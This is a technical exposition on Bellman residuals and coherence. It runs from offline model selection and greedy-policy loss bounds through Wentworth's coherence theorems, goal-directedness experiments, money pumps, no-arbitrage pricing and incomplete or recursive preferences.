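Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argued that researchers had given up on residuals too early. They studied how to pick the best policy from many candidates using only logged data, where each candidate is the greedy policy of some learned Q. They proved that a low mean squared residual guarantees accurate values and a good policy if the data include every action in every state often enough and the residual estimate is accurate. In their view, earlier attempts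 failed because one of these conditions didn't hold, or because every candidate had a large residual.

Zitovsky and colleagues train a second predictor for each candidate's lookahead values, as in the correction by Antos and colleagues, but then measure directly how far the candidate is from those predictions. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had objected that estimating residuals this way requires choosing a suitable class of functions for the second predictor, which is itself an unsolved selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that predicting a lookahead value is ordinary regression, so one can choose the predictor by its error on held-out data.

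They tested the method on four Atari games, with three datasets per game and 100 candidates per dataset. The scores below are for the five candidates that each method ranked highest, where 0% means the worst possible five and 100% the best:

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated squared residual | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
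| Fitted Q-evaluation (one dataset per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

These results are compatible with those of Fujimoto and colleagues, because all the Atari candidates came from variants of DQN and none came from direct residual minimisation. A measure can be useful for comparing evaluators that weren't trained to minimise it and still be misleading about one that was.

Zitovsky and colleagues also found that residuals are a poor guide to which candidate is best when they are all large. In a problem with four states, the candidate with the smallest residual among the high-residual group earned 0.185, while the best in that group earned 0.953. On Atari, their method made poor selections when all the candidates were shallow networks, whose residuals stayed large throughout training. It also took almost a week per Atari dataset on six A100 GPUs.

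### What small residuals guarantee about decisions

If an agent uses an evaluator only to choose actions, the ratings can be wrong as long as they rank the actions correctly. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, note that adding a constant to every rating leaves the greedy policy unchanged. An evaluator that rates every state 100 too high can therefore lead to perfect play, provided every action leads to another state with the same bias. If one action ends the episode with a known payoff, the inflated ratings will make continuing look too attractive.

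A general bound limits how much a greedy agent can lose. Suppose the best-action residual is at most ε in absolute value at every state, and let π be the greedy policy for V. Since π takes the action that attains the maximum, V has the same residuals for π as for the best action. By the earlier bound on value error, V is within ε/(1 − γ) of Vπ.

V is also within ε/(1 − γ) of V⋆. If the largest gap between them is d, then TV is within γd of V⋆, because T is a contraction and leaves V⋆ unchanged. V is within ε of TV, so d ≤ ε + γd, which gives d ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Since both Vπ and V⋆ are this close to V, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with optimal play.

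Comparing both values with TV instead of V gives a slightly better result. One application of T multiplies the distance to V⋆ by at most γ, and because TV is also the lookahead of V under π, it multiplies the distance to Vπ by at most γ as well. The loss is therefore at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits this form to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). Petrik and Zilberstein quote it without the γ in the numerator, which makes little difference when γ = 0.99 (200ε instead of 198ε).

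A small example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. From a state A, the agent can go to X or Y, with no immediate reward, and then stays there forever. X pays 0.8 per step and Y pays 1. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 8 and 10. Suppose the evaluator rates both at 9, and A at 8.1:

| State | Rating | Lookahead value | Residual | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
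| X | 9 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9 | +0.1 | 8 |
| Y | 9 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | −0.1 | 10 |

The agent is indifferent at A and may go to X, which gives it 7.2 instead of 9. The loss of 1.8 equals the bound, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9). The example works only if the residuals have opposite signs, since the evaluator must overrate X and underrate Y. Petrik and Zilberstein give half the usual bound, ε/(1 − γ), for an evaluator that never rates a state below its lookahead value.

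The bound is much stronger than one obtained through value error. Singh and Yee popularised a bound on the greedy policy's loss, which the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest value error. Since the value error can be as large as ε/(1 − γ), combining the two results gives 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 19,800ε when γ = 0.99. This is a hundred times larger, because it allows for errors that vary from state to state in ways that the small residuals rule out.

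The discount factor isn't essential either. *CC-AOS* (2026) proves a version for problems in which an agent must decide when to stop within a fixed number of steps. The loss is at most twice the sum, over the remaining steps, of the largest residual at each step. If that residual is ε at every step and h steps remain, the bound is 2hε.

In some problems the loss is far smaller. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) shows that, with continuous states and actions, the loss near the optimum is at most proportional to the square of the residual under certain stability conditions. Halving the residual then divides the bound by four. Roughly, when the value of an action varies smoothly, choosing one close to the best loses little value. This reasoning doesn't apply to the example with X and Y, because a tiny change in either rating can switch the agent from one to the other.

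All these worst-case bounds need the largest residual over every state, which an agent can't measure in a large problem. Petrik and Zilberstein derive an exact formula that shows what the residuals it does encounter leave out. For an agent that starts at s₀ and follows the greedy policy,

loss = V⋆(s₀) − V(s₀) + expected discounted sum of the residuals along the way

In the problem with states S, L and R, the agent that looks one step ahead finds a residual of +0.2 at S and none at R, so it can learn from its own experience that the rating of 0.7 was 0.2 too high for the way it plays. Its actual loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1, but calculating this requires the optimal value of S, 0.6, which depends on the better ending beyond L.

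## Which goals a consistent value function can serve

Judging one ending better than another requires knowing the payoffs. In a trained system the payoffs may be unknown, because the evaluator may have come to track something other than what its designers rewarded. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that the Bellman equation is still informative in this case, because an evaluator that violates it can't be the value function of any goal that concerns only final outcomes.

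### Value functions as stored results

The argument starts with caching, a standard programming technique. A program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, runs much faster if it stores its results instead of recomputing them. If the cache is corrupted, a few neighbouring entries can be enough to reveal it. For example, consecutive entries of 3, 5 and 11 can't all be right, because 3 + 5 is 8, although these entries alone don't show which of them is wrong.

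A cache can pass this check everywhere without containing the Fibonacci numbers. For example, a cache that begins 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11 follows the same rule but contains the Lucas numbers. The rule determines the sequence only together with the first two entries.

In Wentworth's view, a value function is also a cache that saves the agent from searching to the end before every decision. Learning can corrupt this cache. For example, someone who keeps hearing that spreading a certain message is important may come to value spreading it, whether or not this serves anything else they want.

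Wentworth's example is a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and the game can assign any point value to any number.

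From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The value of 23 with two turns left must therefore equal the highest of those four numbers' values with one turn left. The table shows this calculation for two goals. The player's score is the final number under the first goal and 99 minus the final number under the second.

| Number with one turn left | Best final number, high numbers score | Value | Best final number, low numbers score | Value |
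|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 70 | 70 | 22 | 77 |
| 25 | 76 | 76 | 24 | 75 |
| 22 | 24 | 24 | 11 | 88 |
| 70 | 72 | 72 | 35 | 64 |

With two turns left, 23 is worth 76 under the first goal and 88 under the second. The player's best first move also changes, from adding 2 to subtracting 1. But the equation is the same in both cases, because it depends only on which numbers the player can reach from 23. The goal affects the calculation only by setting the values of the final numbers.

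Suppose an evaluator rates 23 at 80 with two turns left, and rates the four numbers that can follow it at 70, 76, 24 and 72. No way of awarding points for final numbers could make all five ratings correct, because the rating of 23 would have to equal the highest of the other four, which is 76. So the evaluator is not the value function of any goal about final outcomes, and we can conclude this without knowing what it was trained to do.

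An evaluator that satisfies every Bellman equation is the value function of exactly one goal about final outcomes, and its ratings of the final numbers show which. Every such goal has a consistent value function, including complete indifference, for which every rating is the same. Consistency therefore doesn't favour any of these goals over another.

### Rewards along the way

All of this assumes that payoffs come only at the end. If rewards can come at any step and we are free to choose them, every evaluator passes the test. Take any Q, even a table of random numbers, and define the reward as

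r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Adding γE[ max Q(s′, a′) ] to this reward gives Q(s, a), so every residual is zero. When γ is below 1, the random table is therefore the optimal value function for this reward.

The ratings of 0.7 for S, 0.4 for L and 0.5 for R are inconsistent if only the endings give reward, but they can be made consistent in the same way. If the agent also receives a reward of 0.2 for moving from S to R and −0.2 for moving from L to the ending worth 0.6, then L is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and S is worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so all three ratings are correct.

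Wentworth acknowledges this, and in a reply to a commenter shows how to work backwards from the last step to find short-term payoffs that justify an arbitrary value function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's version of a similar, older objection to coherence arguments, in which any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, maximises some utility function.

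Restricting the rewards can make the test somewhat informative again. If the reward may depend on the current state but not on the action, then Q(s, a) − γE[ max Q(s′, a′) ] must be the same for every action available in a state, and a random Q table will almost certainly fail. This restriction doesn't help with V, because V has only one residual per state and a reward for that state can cancel it. When the rewards are known, as in chess, we can't choose them to cancel the residuals, so the objection doesn't apply. The objection matters when we don't know a system's goal and hope to learn about it from the residuals.

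Wentworth replies that the interesting case is a goal far in the future, because it constrains the value of everything that comes before it. If payoffs can be chosen freely at every step, any behaviour maximises something, even a rock's. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) compares this to electric fields. Any field is possible given some arrangement of charges, but in a region without charges the field has to obey much stricter equations. Likewise, the Bellman equation is informative over stretches where the agent receives no reward. It remains informative with a few intermediate rewards, as long as they are far enough apart.

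It is hard to know which stretches are empty. In a comment on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that there are other options besides single-minded pursuit of a distant goal and being like a rock. His example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity.

Suppose that being out of debt is worth 1 to Bob, and that he can get there only by telling a lie, which bothers him by 0.3. He rates his situation at 0.7 before the lie and at 1 afterwards. If only the final outcome counts, his residual is −0.3. A tester who sees only the ratings can't tell whether Bob has underestimated his prospects or dislikes lying. If the same gap appeared whenever Bob lied and at no other time, a dislike of lying would be the more plausible explanation. But this is a judgement about which rewards are reasonable, and the Bellman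 equation doesn't supply it.

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, earlier sketched an AI with both kinds of preference. It scores each plan on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores. The second score can't be reduced to a ranking of final states, because an AI could take control away from people now and give it back later. A value function that penalized each loss of human control would fail the end-payoff test at those steps even if it contained no error.

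Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and he concedes that a system with no other preferences would be better at bringing about the future it prefers. So Wentworth's test may fit the most single-minded systems well. In other systems, a large residual could indicate either corruption or a preference about conduct.

### Good choices from inconsistent ratings

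A system can act on a value function that breaks the equations and still maximise utility for a goal about final outcomes. Wentworth also concludes that no such system does this, which is too strong. In the number game, suppose we add 5 to every stored value for turn 6 and leave the other turns alone. The equations that link turn 6 to the turns before and after it now fail. But the player only compares values for the same turn, so every comparison gives the same result as before and the player still plays perfectly.

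Ratings that lead to worse choices can still serve some goal. The agent that looks one step ahead makes a mistake by going from S to R, and from L it would take the ending worth 0.6. These choices would be optimal for an agent that likes the ending beyond R best, the 0.6 ending second and the 0.2 ending least, even though the evaluator's own ratings rank the 0.6 ending first.

An evaluator is coherent if its values satisfy the Bellman equations, whereas a policy is coherent, in Wentworth's sense, if its choices are optimal under some consistent value function with payoffs only at the end. A policy can therefore be coherent even if the agent has no evaluator.

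A value function that rates everything equally makes every choice a best choice, so Wentworth suggests either excluding that function or requiring the policy to choose at random between options with equal values. Under the second rule, if a policy always makes the same choice, the value function must rate that choice strictly higher than the alternatives.

The S, L and R problem also makes it easy for a policy to be coherent, since it is a tree, meaning that no two routes lead to the same state. In a tree, every deterministic policy is coherent, because each ending can be given a score of minus the number of times the route to it departs from the policy. From any state, following the policy adds no departures and any other action adds at least one, so the policy's action is always strictly the best. In the example, the ending beyond R scores 0, the 0.6 ending scores −1 and the 0.2 ending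 scores −2, which gives the ranking above.

Byrnes pointed out in a comment on the toy theorem that when an agent always starts in the same place, any path it takes is the best way to reach its endpoint, because no other path leads there.

Text has the same tree structure. Each new token (a word or part of a word) extends a sequence that could only have arisen in that order, so a language model that always picks the same continuation counts as coherent under the policy test whatever it writes. Its valuations of different situations can still contradict each other. The evaluator's equations apply however the states are connected, so the 0.7 at S is inconsistent even in a tree.

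### A theorem for paths that merge

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the conditions under which a policy fails the test. They assume that the number of steps is fixed, that each action has a deterministic outcome, and that only the final state has any value. They also assume that the policy takes the whole state and the time as inputs.

Under these assumptions, we can infer comparisons between final states from the policy's choices. If the policy is optimal, the final state it reaches from a given state and time must be at least as valuable as every other final state it could have reached from there.

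One commenter illustrated this with a building that has two prize rooms, A and B, both reachable from a front door and a side door. Suppose a policy goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. The first choice implies that A is at least as good as B, and the second implies the reverse, so the two must be equally valuable. If A and B are the only final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up.

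The theorem extends this to any number of final states. A policy is optimal only for uniform values if and only if chains of such equalities connect all the final states. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that never moves in an environment where every state can be reached from every other at each step. Staying in a state is optimal only if that state is at least as good as all the others. Since the policy stays in every state, it can be optimal only if all the states are equally good.

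The proof of the other direction starts by grouping the final states that the policy's choices force to have equal value. If more than one group remains, the comparisons between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have forced those groups to be equal too. The groups can therefore be numbered from worst to best, which gives the final states values that are not all equal and for which the policy is optimal.

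Wentworth and Lorell say the result extends easily to approximately optimal agents, but they only sketch how. If a policy always gets within ε of the best achievable value, two contradictory choices show that the final states differ in value by at most ε. Over a chain of ten such links, the difference could be as large as 10ε, so a long chain is weaker evidence about an imperfect agent than about a perfect one.

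The theorem depends on what counts as the same state. If the state in the prize-room example records which door the agent used, then "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, so the paths never merge and there is no contradiction. An agent that prefers to walk straight ahead could have good reason to choose A from one door and B from the other.

Byrnes noted that the laws of physics preserve such records in principle, so a preference for never using one's little finger could be rewritten as an absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules years later. He considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, different actions can lead to the same state. Wentworth replied that real agents can't observe the state of every molecule, so the theorem's assumptions already don't hold for them.

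Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent can't see which but always goes left. Sometimes it gets the prize when it could have gotten nothing, and sometimes it gets nothing when it could have gotten the prize. The theorem's reasoning would imply that the agent values the two outcomes equally, even though it may want the prize very much.

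The proof fails when part of the state is hidden, because the agent's choices then depend on its beliefs about the state, not only on the state itself. Anyone inferring its values would also have to infer its probabilities. The agent might also act just to leave itself a record for later, which would be pointless if it could always see the whole state. Wentworth and Lorell say that hidden state "completely destroys the proof", but that extending the proof to actions with random outcomes would be easy. Since almost every real agent has incomplete information, the theorem is better seen as a demonstration that policy coherence can have content than as a test for real systems.

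### Experiments in toy environments

The theorem also gives only a yes or no answer. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), the first report from a project led by Dylan Xu, proposed a graded measure instead. Every policy is optimal for some reward function if the rewards are unrestricted, so the project asked how many reward functions a policy is optimal for. It compared two ways of drawing a policy: picking one completely at random, or drawing a random reward function and then finding an optimal policy for it. The score of a policy π is

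G(π) = probability of drawing π through a reward function / probability of drawing π at random

Computing this directly would require solving for the best policy under an enormous number of reward functions. The project instead trained a classifier on an equal mix of policies from the two sources to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from a reward function. By Bayes' theorem, G is p/(1 − p), so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 4. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most transitions. It is closer to Wentworth's case because it leaves long stretches without reward.

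Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tested the measure on 10,000 random environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions had deterministic outcomes, and every state had one action that stayed in place. The best clue to a policy's origin was how often it stayed in place, followed by how many next states were available from the states it visited. Policies that were optimal for some reward tended to stay in place less often and visit states with more available next states.

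However, the classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones in these small environments. The measure also had little to detect when the environment had less structure. When transition probabilities were randomised, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies.

A larger test used Taxi, a simulated game with 500 states in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera trained 50 Q tables on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the resulting policies apart. To check whether the scores tracked Wentworth's definition, they took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any value function.

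*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), an earlier report on the project, reported that the classifiers' scores matched intuition on test cases that included scrambled policies like these. In Xu and Rivera's later test, the scrambled policies scored about the same as the originals. Swapping actions in pairs, so that the taxi moved in the opposite direction but stayed put in the same states as before, didn't change the scores either. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were detecting something other than Wentworth's coherence, such as how often the taxi stayed put. They also warned against putting much weight on these benchmarks, because there is no agreed list of coherent policies to check a classifier against.

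They considered the possibility that Wentworth's definition was the wrong standard, and set up a direct test of it. At intervals during the training of a Taxi Q table, they measured the average of

| Q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) |

This gap is the absolute residual without the reward, which is appropriate when rewards come only at the end. Taxi gives a reward at every step: −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery. If the Q table is exactly right, the gap at each step equals the size of the reward, so it is at least 1, while a table of zeros has no gap even though it contains no information about the game. The gap therefore can't show whether training on Taxi makes an evaluator more coherent unless the rewards are put back in.

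*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tests a different measure, also on policies in a small simulated environment. Measured with respect to the environment's reward, goal-directedness fell towards zero as the policy became less optimal. It also fell for optimal policies as the task became easier, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

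When the measure didn't specify the goal in advance, the score on easy tasks stayed higher. The optimal policy always went to the nearest of several goal squares, so its behaviour was compatible with both the broad goal of reaching any goal square and the narrow goal of reaching only the ones it visited. A consistent value function for the same agent could distinguish the two goals, because it would also assign values to the goal squares that the agent never visits.

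## Bellman consistency compared with money pumps

Philosophers and economists often test coherence differently, by asking whether someone could exploit an agent's preferences to drain its money. Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers a cookie to pizza, pizza to a carrot, and a carrot to a cookie. Suppose it starts with a cookie and will pay at least a cent for each swap it prefers. A dealer trades it the carrot for the cookie and a cent, then the pizza for the carrot and a cent, then the cookie for the pizza and a cent. The agent has its original cookie again but three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

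This is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. Economists also use the loss to measure inconsistency. Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed this in 2011, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) applies it to scanner data on shoppers' purchases.

### Why state values can't go round in a circle

A value function gives each state one number, and numbers can't rank states in a circle. Suppose an agent can always stay where it is for free, and moves only when V rises by more than the cost of the move. If it goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀, its total payment must be less than

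[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₀) − V(s₂)] = 0

so it never pays for a round trip. On a one-way trip it pays less than the rise in V from start to finish. If all its ratings are between 0 and 1, no series of moves can cost it more than 1, however long the series and however inaccurate the ratings.

Action values don't give this protection. Suppose three states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay for free or move to the next for 0.1. A Q table assigns 0 to staying and 1 to moving in every state. The agent always moves, so it circles forever and loses 0.3 per lap.

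The table is inconsistent. It implies that every state is worth 1, the rating of the best action there. Without discounting, the lookahead value is 0 + 1 = 1 for staying and −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 for moving. The residuals are −1 for staying and +0.1 for moving. An agent that looked one step ahead instead of reading its choice from the table would stay.

### Residuals around a cycle

The residuals on the moves in one lap add up to 0.3, exactly what the agent loses. This holds for any cycle that a greedy agent follows without discounting, provided its moves have certain outcomes. Write V(s) for the highest Q in state s, and c for the cost of the move from s to s′. The residual is then

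V(s) − ( −c + V(s′) ) = V(s) − V(s′) + c

Over a full lap, every state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the values cancel:

sum of residuals = total cost of the lap

An evaluator whose residuals are all zero on a cycle therefore can't lose money on it, and if no residual exceeds ε, it loses at most nε in a lap of n steps. We can infer much less about the residuals from the absence of a losing cycle, because positive and negative residuals can cancel, and in many problems the agent never returns to a state, so there are no cycles to check.

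With discounting, the values no longer cancel completely:

sum of residuals = total cost of the lap + (1 − γ) × sum of the ratings

In the ring with γ = 0.9, each move has a residual of 0.2, and the residuals add up to 0.6 per lap. Of that total, 0.3 is the money lost and the other 0.3 comes from the ratings.

The extra term allows a perfectly consistent agent to lose money on a cycle. Suppose a lender repeatedly offers 1 now in return for 1.05 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the repayment at 0.945, so it borrows every time. Its consistent ratings are about 0.29 before the loan and −0.79 when it has to repay. Each cycle returns it to the same state with 0.05 less, but this isn't a mistake by its own standards, because it prefers money sooner. The agent keeps losing money only because it can't refuse to repay. If it could stay put for free in every state, consistency would require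 V(s) ≥ γV(s). No rating could then be negative, and the formula would rule out a losing cycle.

A different problem arises when there is no discounting and no last step. Suppose an agent can accept n/(n + 1) at the nth offer or wait for the next, and gets nothing if it waits forever. A rating of 1 at every offer is consistent, and it is also the optimal value in the sense that the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. But a greedy agent compares each offer with the 1 it expects from waiting, so it never accepts. With γ = 0.9, it would accept the third offer, worth 0.75, because waiting for the next offer of 0.8 is worth only 0.72.

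Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which an agent receives more money with each trade but must return it all, plus a fee, if it accepts every trade in an infinite series. Critics use such cases to argue that money pumps prove too much, since agents with reasonable preferences can also be exploited. Gustafsson replies that accepting every trade can't be rationally required. If it were, an agent with foresight would refuse the first trade to avoid the eventual loss.

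### Buying at one rating and selling at another

An agent that relies on a learned evaluator can also lose money without visiting any state twice. In the problem with states S, L and R, the evaluator rated S at 0.7, L at 0.4 and R at 0.5. Suppose someone sells the agent the claim on S, meaning the right to play from S and keep whatever payoff follows. The agent pays 0.7, a fair price by the evaluator's rating. It then looks one step ahead, moves to R, and sells the claim for its new rating of 0.5, so it again owns nothing and has lost 0.2.

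This loss is the residual at S. The agent's ratings are never circular at any one time, but the price it pays at S is inconsistent with the price it will accept after making the move it prefers. If the agent buys a claim, collects the rewards and sells the claim several steps later, its loss is the sum of the residuals along the way, with later residuals discounted.

To exploit a negative residual, the other party must get the agent to sell first. The evaluator rates L at 0.4, but L's lookahead value is 0.6. If the agent sells the claim on L for 0.4 and buys it back for 0.6 once play has reached the better ending, it again loses 0.2.

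Both schemes assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) points out that arguments from sure loss usually make this assumption without stating it. A cautious agent could buy only at least 0.1 below its rating and sell only at least 0.1 above it. It would then pay at most 0.6 for the claim on S and accept no less than 0.6 for the claim on R. The scheme would earn nothing, even though the evaluator would be just as inconsistent.

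Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning system out of such trades. Each action belongs to a separate trader, and the traders bid for the current state. The winner takes its action, collects the reward and sells the resulting state at the next auction, so its profit is

r + γ × next winning bid − price paid

If the prices equal the ratings, this is the residual with its sign reversed. The winner of Chang and colleagues' auction pays the second-highest bid, so they give every trader a clone with the same valuations to make the price equal the winning bid. They prove that if all traders bid their optimal Q values, none can gain by changing its bid alone, and the traders together choose optimal actions. The idea goes back to Holland's bucket brigade of 1985. Baum's Hayek system of 1996 removed traders that ran out of money, so it would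 eventually have removed a trader that kept paying 0.7 and receiving 0.5.

### When the next state depends on chance

Suppose an evaluator rates a state at 0.7, and a fair coin toss leads to a state it rates at 0.9 on heads or 0.4 on tails. The lookahead value is 0.65, so the residual is 0.05. An agent that buys the claim at 0.7 and sells it after the toss at the new rating gains 0.2 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. It loses 0.05 on average, but a loss is not guaranteed.

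The loss becomes certain if the agent will also bet on the coin at even odds. The other party offers a bet in which the agent pays 0.25 on heads and receives 0.25 on tails:

| Coin | Buying and selling the claim | Bet on the coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tails | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The bet pays the difference between the lookahead value and the next state's rating, which is 0.65 − 0.9 on heads and 0.65 − 0.4 on tails. The difference always averages to zero under the probabilities used in the lookahead, so an agent that accepts those probabilities considers the bet fair. The same construction works for any number of outcomes and turns a positive residual into a sure loss of the same size.

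If the agent refuses to bet, its loss is only probable, though repetition makes it very likely. Over 400 independent trades, the expected loss is 20, with a standard deviation of 5.

By contrast, an agent that thinks heads has a 60% chance has a lookahead value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, so it has no residual under its own model, and no bet at its odds can guarantee a loss. The agent gains 0.2 on heads, so it would have to lose more than 0.2 on the bet to end up behind there. At its odds, the same bet would then pay it more than 0.3 on tails, which covers its loss of 0.3 there. Someone who knows that the coin is fair can still expect to profit from this agent, but only because the agent is wrong about the coin.

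### De Finetti, no-arbitrage pricing and reflection

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected prices to probabilities. As *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) states his theorem, either someone can choose stakes that guarantee a gain, or some assignment of probabilities makes every price an expected value. The paper adds that if the guaranteed gain is small relative to the stakes, the prices are close to expected values, with an error proportional to the gain. The largest guaranteed gain can therefore serve as a score, as in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026).

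De Finetti's theorem covers prices quoted at one time. Finance extends it to trading over time. To rule out a guaranteed profit, today's price for an asset must equal the discounted expected value of tomorrow's price plus any dividend. This condition has the same form as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with prices in place of ratings and dividends in place of rewards.

However, no-arbitrage pricing lets us choose the probabilities to fit the prices. A price of 0.7 today is compatible with prices of 0.9 or 0.4 tomorrow, because a 60% probability of 0.9 gives an average of 0.7. There is a guaranteed profit only if the market also prices the coin at even odds, and the bet in the table supplies that price. The Bellman residual is calculated from given probabilities, so it can be nonzero where there is no arbitrage. When the outcome of a move is certain, as in the move from S to R, no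 choice of probabilities can reconcile 0.7 with 0.5, and both tests give a discrepancy of 0.2.

Van Fraassen's reflection principle, from 1984, applies a similar requirement to beliefs. If you knew that tomorrow you would give an event a probability of 0.4, you should give it 0.4 today, so today's probability should be the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow. For an evaluator that estimates the chance of winning under a fixed policy, this averaging requirement is the martingale property, which is the same as the Bellman equation.

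Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much a violation could cost. They consider a betting scheme that limits the agent's liability, and find that the largest fraction of its wealth that someone could extract for certain is

D / (1 + D)

where D is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its expected later prediction. For a win or a loss, D is just the difference between the two probabilities. Ratings of 0.7 now and 0.65 on average later give D = 0.05, so the agent could lose about 4.8% of its wealth.

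An inconsistency can also affect decisions when nobody is trying to exploit it. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for the value of new data agree if a model is coherent, but for every approximate model they tested, the formulas often chose different data. How much this harmed the results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. A large disagreement hardly affected the choice when it was nearly the same for every option, for the same reason that adding a constant to every rating usually doesn't change the choice.

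Reflection also isn't always good advice. Someone who expects to get drunk tonight and then feel sure they can drive shouldn't feel sure of it now. Likewise, if a deep search has shown that L is worth 0.6, an agent can be right to rate S at 0.6 even though its evaluator will later rate L at 0.4.

### Preferences that a value function leaves out

A Bellman residual can be computed only if the evaluator gives each state a number. Any two numbers are comparable, so the test assumes completeness, which means that for every pair of options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

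Real preferences may be incomplete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. No pair of numbers can represent the gap, because equal ratings for the egg and the album would also make the egg plus a dollar better than the album.

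An evaluator trained to output numbers will still rate both, and its ratings can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the preference data used to align AI systems with human values for a similar reason. The people who provide the data have to choose between options they may find incomparable, and the resulting choices can make a fully rational person look irrational.

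The ordinary Bellman equation also assumes that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. In 1978, Kreps and Porteus proposed a more general kind of preference, now known as recursive utility. Epstein and Zin later developed a version that economists widely use to study saving and asset prices. Under recursive utility, the value of a state still depends only on the immediate payoff and the values of the next states, but the agent may combine those next values in a way other than averaging.

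For example, suppose an agent will receive 1 at the next step and then either 0 or 8, depending on a fair coin. It values a gamble by averaging the square roots of the possible payoffs and squaring the result. If the toss comes after the payment of 1, the remaining gamble is worth (√8 / 2)² = 2, and the whole sequence is worth 3. If the toss comes before the payment, the agent faces a gamble between totals of 1 and 9, which is worth ((1 + 3) / 2)² = 4.

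The payoffs and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent that maximises the expected utility of its payoffs must value the two cases equally. The agent in this example, however, would give up as much as 1 to hear the result early, even if it couldn't act on the news. Its ratings satisfy a Bellman-type equation at every state, but a tester who used the ordinary average would compare the rating of 2 before the late toss with an average of 4 and report a residual of −2.

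### The axioms behind discounted reward

What would an agent's preferences have to be like for the ordinary equation to be the right one? The usual starting point is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent ranks gambles by expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, it prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
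- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies equivalent axioms to state-policy pairs and adds three more. Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state must be equally good there. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after taking that action. Finally, changes to a policy that take effect only in the very distant future must make almost no difference.

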